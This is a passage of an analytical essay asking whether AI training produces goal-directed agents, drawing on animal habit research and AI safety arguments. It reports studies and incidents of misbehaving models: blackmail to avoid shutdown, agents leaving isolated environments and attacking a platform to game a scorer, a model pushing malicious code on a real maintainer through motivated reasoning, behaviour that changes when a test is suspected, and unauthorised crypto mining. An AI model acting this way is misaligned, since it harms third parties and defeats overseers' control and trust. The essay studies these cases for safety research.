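A harder problem is that a mouse may want cheese but be bad at finding it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a newer method that first measures what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability. They add that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another.

Some researchers object to looking inside networks because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This result is a good reason not to expect one detector to work on every network. It is weaker evidence against the Sokoban probes, which read activity instead of weights and only had to work on the network that supplied their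 training data.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or to stop being hungry. Experiments can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time, as Brown and Young did with color and shape, though some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, but a simulation where the outcome's value never changes would omit the test that animal researchers rely on most.

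## Evidence from language models

Language models should be easier to test for outcome sensitivity than a network that plays CoinRun, because researchers can tell a language model in a sentence that coins have become worthless, which they can't do with the network. But it is harder to work out what a language model's training rewarded, because developers train it in several stages.

### What each stage of training rewards

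In the first stage, called pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each word, or part of a word, from what came before. Training reduces

loss = −log p(next word | earlier words)

During pretraining, a model that gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. Whatever the model predicts, its next input is the word the writer actually wrote, so pretraining can't reward an output for its consequences. Pretraining can still teach a model a lot about the consequences of actions, because people often write about them. Predicting what a character in a story will do next often requires working out what the character wants.

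Developers then train the model to imitate examples of good responses. They follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs affect what happens next and its score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this stage for the research organization Epoch AI. The interviewees worked at AI laboratories and at companies that build training material for them.

An environment is a setting where the model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel site. A task gives the model an objective, and a grader, usually a program or another language model, scores the attempt. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city or to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, but the interviewees also described rapid growth in office tasks and a growing interest in longer tasks.

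Some training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task. In simplified form,

credit for an attempt = its score − average score of all attempts at the task

If 2 of 64 attempts succeed and score 1, the average score is about 0.03, so each success gets a credit of 0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. If all 64 succeed or all fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. One suggested that developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, which would allow little overtraining on it.

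Training strengthens any behavior that passes the grader's check, including cheating. For example, models have looked up solutions or found them in later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. The interviewees consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of a training environment.

Developers can make this training more varied in three ways. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that people often confuse the three.

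| What developers add | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More tries at the same spreadsheet table | The goals and the rules |
| Tasks | Other jobs in the same spreadsheet program | The rules |
| Environments | Programs with different commands, or commands with different effects | Not necessarily either |

Adding tasks varies the goal in a fixed environment, as in the 2025 theorem on world models, while adding environments varies what actions cause. Zhang and colleagues argue that more attempts and more tasks mainly make a model better under one set of rules. They argue that a model needs environments that behave differently to learn how to work out new rules by trying things, and that rewriting an environment's code doesn't count if the model would observe the same results. Their position paper assumes that agents often fail when the rules change and does not report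 an experiment to show it.

### Familiar answers to altered questions

Language models, like people, sometimes give the usual answer to a well-known riddle even when the riddle has been changed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, though they chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that changed details such as names or layout but required the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

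The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries, or 16 times in a row, averaged only 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made most of its errors on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Occasional random slips would also produce a gap between the two scores, but they don't fit this model's results. It was right 97.8% of the time, so random errors would have given it about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row, and the actual figure was 92.4%.

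A model that failed one of those questions was only slightly more likely to fail the others in the same group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of the 108 answers to that variant were wrong, compared with only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. The models had the skill, but whether they used it successfully depended on details that should not have mattered.

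About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image rather than from habit. A small change of layout may make an image harder for a model to read in ways that people don't notice. In 8% of wrong answers, which is less than 1% of all answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. The 8% is approximate, because another language model classified the errors and Kelly and colleagues checked only some of its labels by hand. People make such mistakes too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

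An altered riddle, like the swapped keys in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, tests whether a model can override a familiar response, not whether its behavior depends on the value of the result. More reasoning seems to help models, as more time helped Hardwick's participants. When Kelly and colleagues reduced one model's reasoning from high to low, its success on whole groups of mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision questions it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A model that reasons less may also make more mistakes in following the steps, so the drop doesn't show that the extra errors were familiar answers.

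### Safety training that stays in one setting

Developers also train models to behave well, but what the models learn can be tied to particular situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 invented cases much like the test dilemmas, in all of which the AI behaved well, reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses more often discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

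Kutasov and colleagues also used a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training the model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas improved the audit results, while training it on cases like the original test did not. The model never faced a dilemma itself in the advice examples, but they worked as well on the original test as a set of test-like cases 28 times larger.

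Their explanation is that the advice taught the model why some actions are better than others. The effect of the last step in preparing the advice supports this well. In that step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. The trained model misbehaved 19% of the time without this step and about 1% of the time with it. But the largest set of test-like cases apparently contained ethical reasoning too, and the model trained on it did less well on the audit. Models may therefore be better at applying the reasons they learn to new situations when the training examples don't resemble one particular test.

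Claude Sonnet 4's behavior also depended on details that should have been irrelevant. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas in the dilemmas it could use tools such as email. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations made the training carry over somewhat better, even though the model never needed them.

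Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on cases like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues add that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. A model that refuses to blackmail in one setting but not in another has learned something tied to the setting, as a rat's habit can be tied to one chamber. These experiments did not test whether the refusal is a habit in the strict sense.

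### Long work toward a result

Other evidence points to much more flexible behavior. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Agents have met that standard on some projects.

An agent is unlikely to finish such a project by repeating one practiced response, since every client wants something different. It could still succeed by combining many learned procedures. The client also wants the work throughout the project, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent would stop if the work became useless.

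An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives better evidence of what agents were working toward. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at the company investigating it for METR, an independent evaluator, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents were taking a cybersecurity test in environments that should have been isolated from each other, but they communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

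In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a general way to cheat, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats. If they had only been repeating a learned way of solving such problems, they probably would not have kept looking for information about the scorer and changing their approach. Their behavior seems to have depended on knowing what earns a good score.

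Training could also have taught the agents to probe graders as a general routine, because a cheat that passes the check earns a reward. An experiment could test this by telling some agents, partway through a task, that nobody will use their score. If they still put as much effort into probing the grader, they were probably not working toward a good score.

### The Mythos 5 replay

The closest thing to a devaluation test so far came from another security incident. The UK government's AI Security Institute had several models attempt a hacking exercise to find a hidden piece of information called a flag. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept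 it, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tested whether better information would have stopped it. The investigators went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and gave it a summary of its work so far, as developers commonly do in long tasks. They added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. In separate runs, the investigators asked it whether continuing would harm a real person. UK AISI also discussed the results in an October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

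Given about four of the 16 added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

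A larger evaluation used 100 invented scenarios of the same kind, all simulated.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
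| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rates for the newest Anthropic models are hard to interpret because these models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and they might behave differently when they don't suspect it. Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain, because the model wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

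### Did knowledge of the harm guide the action?

One interpretation of the replay is that Mythos 5 knew the attack would be harmful, but this knowledge did not guide what it did. Some overtrained rats are in a similar position, since they still know what the lever produces but press it anyway. The other interpretation is that the knowledge did guide its actions, but Mythos 5 was pursuing the flag and gave the harm little weight. In that case it was goal-directed in the narrow sense. Its choice would depend on something like

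value of attacking = p(flag | attack) × value of flag − w × p(harm | attack)

where w is the weight it gives to harm. Suppose the attack has a 20% chance of leading to the flag, the flag is worth 1, and w is 0.05. If the probability of harm rises from 10% to 100%, the value of attacking falls only from 0.195 to 0.15. New evidence that the maintainer is real would then change the model's answers but not its choice.

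*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four similar incidents and found support for both interpretations. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site while maintaining that the site was simulated. The researchers replayed the moment before it committed to this plan. Realistic details raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from 11% to 88%, but it left the intended exercise about 45% of the time either way.

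Stating plainly that the site was on the public internet had a much larger effect. Mythos 5 did not continue along the original route in any replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the software instead. A model that pursues the flag and gives some weight to harm would be expected to avoid a real target and look for another way to the same result. The effects of the obstacles in the table also suggest goal pursuit, because a model that holds back when an attack looks unlikely to work is responding to what the attack would achieve.

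Another Anthropic experiment fits better with the idea that the model's knowledge fails to guide its actions. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. If the model had simply judged the flag more important than the rule, the timing should have made little difference. However, a reminder is an instruction, so this is only indirect evidence about how the model uses what it knows about harm.

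Mythos 5 may also have stopped treating the maintainer as real during the task. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after every turn, it described the maintainer as simulated more and more often, although it had no good evidence for this. Its justifications were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. All the clearly invalid justifications they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it because it helped models finish tasks, but they had little information about the training. An answer at the start of a run may therefore not describe what the model was assuming when it acted.

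All these replays changed the information the model had about the harm. None made the flag worthless while leaving the model another goal to pursue. A better test would have two flags, one that the model could reach only by attacking the maintainer and another that it could reach legitimately. Once the model had begun the attack, the experimenters would tell it that one flag, chosen at random, no longer counted, without telling it to stop anything. Because every run would include such a message, the message alone could not explain a difference in behavior between the two conditions. In a second set of runs, both flags would keep their value, but the experimenters would tell the model about a harmless route to the first flag that was as likely to work as the attack.

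| What controls the attack | The flag behind the attack stops counting | An equally good harmless route appears |
|---|---|---|
| A learned response that ignores results | Continues the attack | Continues the attack |
| Pursuit of the flag, without using knowledge of the harm | Switches to the other flag | Has no reason to prefer the harmless route |
| Pursuit of the flag, with little weight on the harm | Switches to the other flag | Prefers the harmless route |

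A model that gives even a small weight to harm should choose a harmless route over an equally good harmful one, so offering both routes would distinguish the two interpretations of the replay. The experimenters would have to question the model throughout in matching runs to check that it still knew which flag counted and accepted that the maintainer was real. The simulation would also have to be convincing, because a model that correctly concluded that nobody could be harmed would have no reason to avoid the attack.

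## How machine learning compares, and the arguments about AI

Whether training makes AI systems goal-directed by default depends partly on how closely it resembles the conditions that make animals goal-directed. The table compares those conditions with three kinds of training. In fixed-task reinforcement learning, an agent practices one game or problem with one reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each result earns.

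| Condition | Effect in animals or evolution | Fixed-task reinforcement learning | Meta-reinforcement learning | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over outcomes | Rats tend to stay goal-directed when faster pressing earns more food, though researchers dispute why | Yes | Yes | No in pretraining, yes in reinforcement learning |
| Predictability of reward | Mixed: rats formed habits when every tone brought food, but mice on fixed intervals stayed goal-directed | High once the agent masters the task | Low early in an episode, higher later | Moderate, since developers prefer tasks the model sometimes fails |
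| Variety of actions and outcomes | Two actions for two foods usually keep rats goal-directed | Many actions, usually one kind of reward | Several actions, usually one kind of reward | Many actions and requested results, but one score |
| Changes in what is wanted | In theory, they give planning an advantage over stored responses | No | Seldom | Yes for the requested result, no for the score |
| Delay | A 20-second delay prevented goal-directed control in rats | Varies with the task | Yes, since exploring pays off later | Often long, with a score only at the end |
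| Length of training | Long training sometimes produces habits | Long, on one task | Long overall, short on each task | Long overall, probably short on most tasks |
| Variation between tasks | Favors learning if the best choice changes between generations but is stable within a lifetime | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of planning | In theory, it favors habits | Usually none | Usually none | Reasoning takes time and computing power, which may not affect the score |

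A delay between action and reward probably matters less for networks than for animals. A rat may not connect a food pellet with a lever press it made 20 seconds earlier, but a training program keeps a complete record of each attempt and can adjust every choice in it. Changes in the goal and variation between tasks matter most, because they determine whether fixed responses can earn as much reward as planning.

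### Rewards that never lose their value

A rat wants food less when it is full and avoids food that has made it ill. But in most reinforcement learning, a coin that earns ten points in a game's first level still earns ten in the last. Suppose one network always heads for coins, and another heads for them only because it has worked out that they are worth ten points. Both earn the same reward in every level, so training doesn't favor the second network, and may favor the first if it is simpler.

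Meta-reinforcement learning usually has the same gap. Researchers could fill it by giving a network separate levels of hunger and thirst, but this would favor planning only if there were too many combinations of hunger, thirst and position for the network to store a response to each.

### Instructions as changing goals

Language models may get this variation from their instructions. One task on a travel site might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing, and the next to find the largest listing that allows dogs. Each link leads to the same page in both tasks, so a model that has learned where the links lead can reuse that knowledge for every task, like the planner in the town with many feeding places.

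This is a good reason to expect language models to be more sensitive to outcomes than the networks that played CoinRun. However, an instruction usually applies until the attempt ends, whereas a rat can lose its appetite halfway through a session. A model could become good at pursuing the goal it was given at the start without learning to stop when the result becomes useless. Developers could teach this by having simulated users cancel or change their requests partway through.

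The score also keeps its value whatever the instruction is. Training could produce a model that pursues the requested result and gets high scores as a by-product, or one that pursues the score and uses the instruction to work out how to get it. The two would behave differently only if the grader was inaccurate enough to reward cheating. A new instruction would completely change what the first model pursues, but the second would still pursue the score.

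Some evidence suggests that models adjust to new consequences without practice. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes an Anthropic test in which models graded transcripts. When the models were told that negative judgments would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, about 74% of their judgments were positive. When they were told that positive judgments would lead to punishment, only 3% were. Both versions mentioned punishment, so the mention alone can't explain the difference. However, this account is second-hand, and a general rule of avoiding whichever answer leads to punishment would produce the same result.

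### Selection for success across varied problems

The best-known argument that training will produce goal-directed systems comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for the options that score best on some objective. A plant, by contrast, follows rules that evolution has already selected. They argue that search becomes more worthwhile as problems become more varied, and illustrate this with a simple model:

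selection applied to each problem = (P − f(x)) / N + x

N is the number of problems, each of which needs a completely different solution. P is the total amount of selection that training can do, in bits, where each bit halves the range of possible policies. The trained system does x bits of its own search on each problem, and building a system that can do this uses f(x) bits of P. Training has to divide the remaining P − f(x) bits among all N problems, but the system can use all x bits on whichever problem it faces.

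Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of searching ability takes 10 bits of training to build. With five problems, training that builds no searching ability can put 200 bits into each problem, and a system that relies entirely on search gets 100 bits on each. With 50 problems, training without search can put only 20 bits into each, while the search system still gets 100, so search is much better.

Results from meta-reinforcement learning support the general idea, since networks trained on varied tasks often learn to adapt. But it is hard to say what counts as a different problem, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. The CoinRun training levels had different layouts, yet running right worked in all of them. A system can also adapt to new problems without planning ahead, by keeping track of what has worked so far. The model therefore gives a reason to expect planning only where no simple rule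 covers most of the problems.

Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons to expect less search. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train most networks than to run them, which favored ready-made rules. That reason has since weakened. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes reasoning models that use extra computation while they work on a task. Another reason still applies. Training sets each weight directly, while evolution works through genes, so training has less need for compact general methods such as search. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny.

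The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on evolution in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they define "wanting" by behavior, so that an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers toward it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. *The Road to Wanting* argues that natural selection kept producing such behavior because general strategies overcome more obstacles than fixed ones.

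One example is a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow and goes inside to inspect the burrow before taking the cricket in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported that he could repeat this 40 times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions.

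The second wasp was more flexible, but she changed her routine only after it had failed, and a model-free learner can do that too. Yudkowsky and Soares count even a thermostat as slightly "wantlike". Their definition is easier to meet than the devaluation test, which a thermostat would fail because it would go on heating an empty house. They also argue that planning must have been useful long before humans evolved, because otherwise mice would have kept brains as small as a spider's. But a larger brain can improve an animal's senses, memory and movement as well, and in Mugan and MacIver's simulations, planning helped only in patchy landscapes.

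The argument from the difficulty of tasks is stronger because it doesn't depend on evolution. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* asks whether an AI could cure a disease such as cancer without persisting, making plans and running its own experiments. Training on long, varied tasks does reward this kind of behavior. Persistence alone is weak evidence of goal-directed control, since overtrained rats persist too. Finding new methods when old ones fail is better evidence, and the OpenAI agents did this when they spent days working out how to get past the scoring system.

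An agent might still be this resourceful only until its task ended. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a lasting drive can help with a task without matching it exactly. Humans, for example, evolved to want hot meals for their own sake, not only as a way to have more descendants. This shows that selection can produce lasting drives, but human appetites also rise and fall, and a new instruction can't cancel a person's hunger the way it can cancel an agent's task.

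Some researchers have asked whether environments that lead to general intelligence are common or rare. Training on chess and Go produced programs that could only play those games, although both games once seemed to require general intelligence. Human evolution is weak evidence that such environments are common, because only a species that had become intelligent could ask the question. This bias matters less for simpler abilities that evolved more than once, as planning may have in jumping spiders, because human existence didn't depend on every case.

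### What reward reinforces

Others doubt that training for reward makes an agent want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. This might strengthen the robot's tendency to grab any trash in the middle of its view. If the robot later learns that the button delivers reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because thinking about reward did not lead to its earlier rewards.

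Turner and Quintin Pope apply a similar idea to people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes their view that human values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated in particular contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to meeting the friend.

Several results fit this picture. The CoinRun networks learned to run to the end of the level, some of Claude's safety training worked mainly in situations like those in training, and a rat can have a habit in one chamber but not in another. But Turner allows that trained agents could also plan. An intelligent version of the robot might plan for a future in which the trash has been put away, and refuse to press the button because pressing it could change what it cares about. This robot would be goal-directed in both the narrow and the broad sense.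 Turner's argument is therefore mainly about which goals training produces, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that these may differ from the training target.

Turner also recognizes that training on a broad range of tasks could make a difference. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, a method that works for only one kind is reinforced only there, while finding out how the grader works might be reinforced in all of them. Turner replies that the same training favors doing the tasks just as strongly. But Turner had not yet analyzed pretrained language models. Such a model has already read about rewards, tests and cheating, so it can think about the score from the start of reinforcement learning. This removes much of the reason to expect that training won't make reward a goal.

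### Differences between evolution and training

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects to using human evolution to predict how AI will develop. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in AI abilities, like the one humans made when their culture began to advance much faster than their genes. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Evolution then changes the species slightly, and most of what the individual learned is lost. AI developers instead put most of their computation into training one large network and keep what it learns.

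Pope cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer loop, but other researchers later got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation. The networks that learned to choose between levers had episodes of only about 100 steps, so useful inner learning can arise without anything like evolution's billion-to-one ratio. Pope's comparison is better evidence about how suddenly abilities might grow than about whether training produces goal-directed agents. Critics add that explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every other question about AI.

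Pope considers learning within a lifetime a more informative comparison than evolution. If so, the experiments on rats and people matter more, and they don't show that either habits or goal-directed control is the default. Evolution had already equipped the subjects' brains for both, so the training conditions mainly determined which one controlled behavior. A network with random weights has to develop both, but a pretrained language model is more like the rat because it has already learned a lot about what actions cause.

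Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, raises a different objection in *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026. Natural selection acts on whole organisms that must survive to reproduce, whereas AI training selects parameters and designs for useful performance. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task but have no basic drive to keep themselves running. The closest biological comparison is breeding domestic animals for traits people want.

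This is a good argument against expecting AI to inherit an animal's drive to survive, but goal-directed control in the narrow sense doesn't require such a drive. A rat can press a lever for a pellet without considering its own survival. Drexler agrees that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, which they may learn from human text or reinforcement learning. But training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

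An agent with a long task may still have reason to keep itself running, because it can't finish if someone turns it off. Drexler accepts this reasoning for systems that actually pursue final goals, and proposes dividing large projects among systems with limited roles, with people making the main decisions. If this arrangement works, very capable AI doesn't have to become dangerous, but developers might still build more independent agents if those are more profitable.

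Chai and Railton argue that intelligence and agency evolved together, because acting lets an animal compare what it expected with what happened. Inborn responses take less mental work but adapt less well to change. Chai and Railton expect agency to become more central to AI for the same reason. That would make AI systems more independent, although users still set most of the goals, as when a passenger gives a self-driving car a destination.

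Language models are a partial exception, since they learned a great deal from predicting text before they acted on anything. Chai and Railton also use "agency" broadly enough to include a sponge larva that swims toward light, so their argument doesn't show that AI will pass a devaluation test. But they give a reason not to be reassured by the absence of evolutionary pressure on AI. Without the selection that favored social emotions and cooperation in humans, AI may lack those restraints as well as the drive to survive.

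### Imitation and reinforcement

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, which trains a system on correct answers, does not. A game-playing network's moves affect its later inputs, unlike an image classifier's answers, and training can favor a move that earns nothing now but makes a later reward possible.

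This corresponds to the first row of the table, control over outcomes. By Butlin's criterion, a language model that has only been pretrained is not an agent, because its predictions during training didn't affect its later inputs. Butlin notes that having goals in this sense is separate from the distinction between goal-directed and habitual behavior. A model-free network that learned to play an Atari game would count as an agent even if it kept collecting an object that had become worthless.

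*Goals Without Authors*, published by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, argues that imitation also gives models goals. People express goals in what they write, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns how someone with those goals would behave. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this goal-directed behavior by training the model to act more coherently. The publication's examples include an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

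Butlin replies to the argument from imitation that a system that copies an agent's choices is still not an agent, because its own training never took the consequences of those choices into account. That may be right as a definition, but a good enough copy would be just as dangerous. It matters more in practice whether the copy would still act sensibly when an outcome changed value in a way its training text had never covered. The Alibaba incident doesn't show whether it would, or whether imitation or reinforcement learning was responsible for what happened.

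Butlin allows that pretraining could supply part of what an agent needs. A chatbot that can predict how a user will respond could choose its replies for their consequences if it could also judge which consequences were better. Pretraining would supply the equivalent of the rat's knowledge of what the lever does, and later training or an instruction would supply the equivalent of its desire for the pellet. Researchers could test this by giving the same model simple devaluation tests before and after reinforcement learning. If it passed before reinforcement learning, imitation would have been enough to make it sensitive to outcomes.
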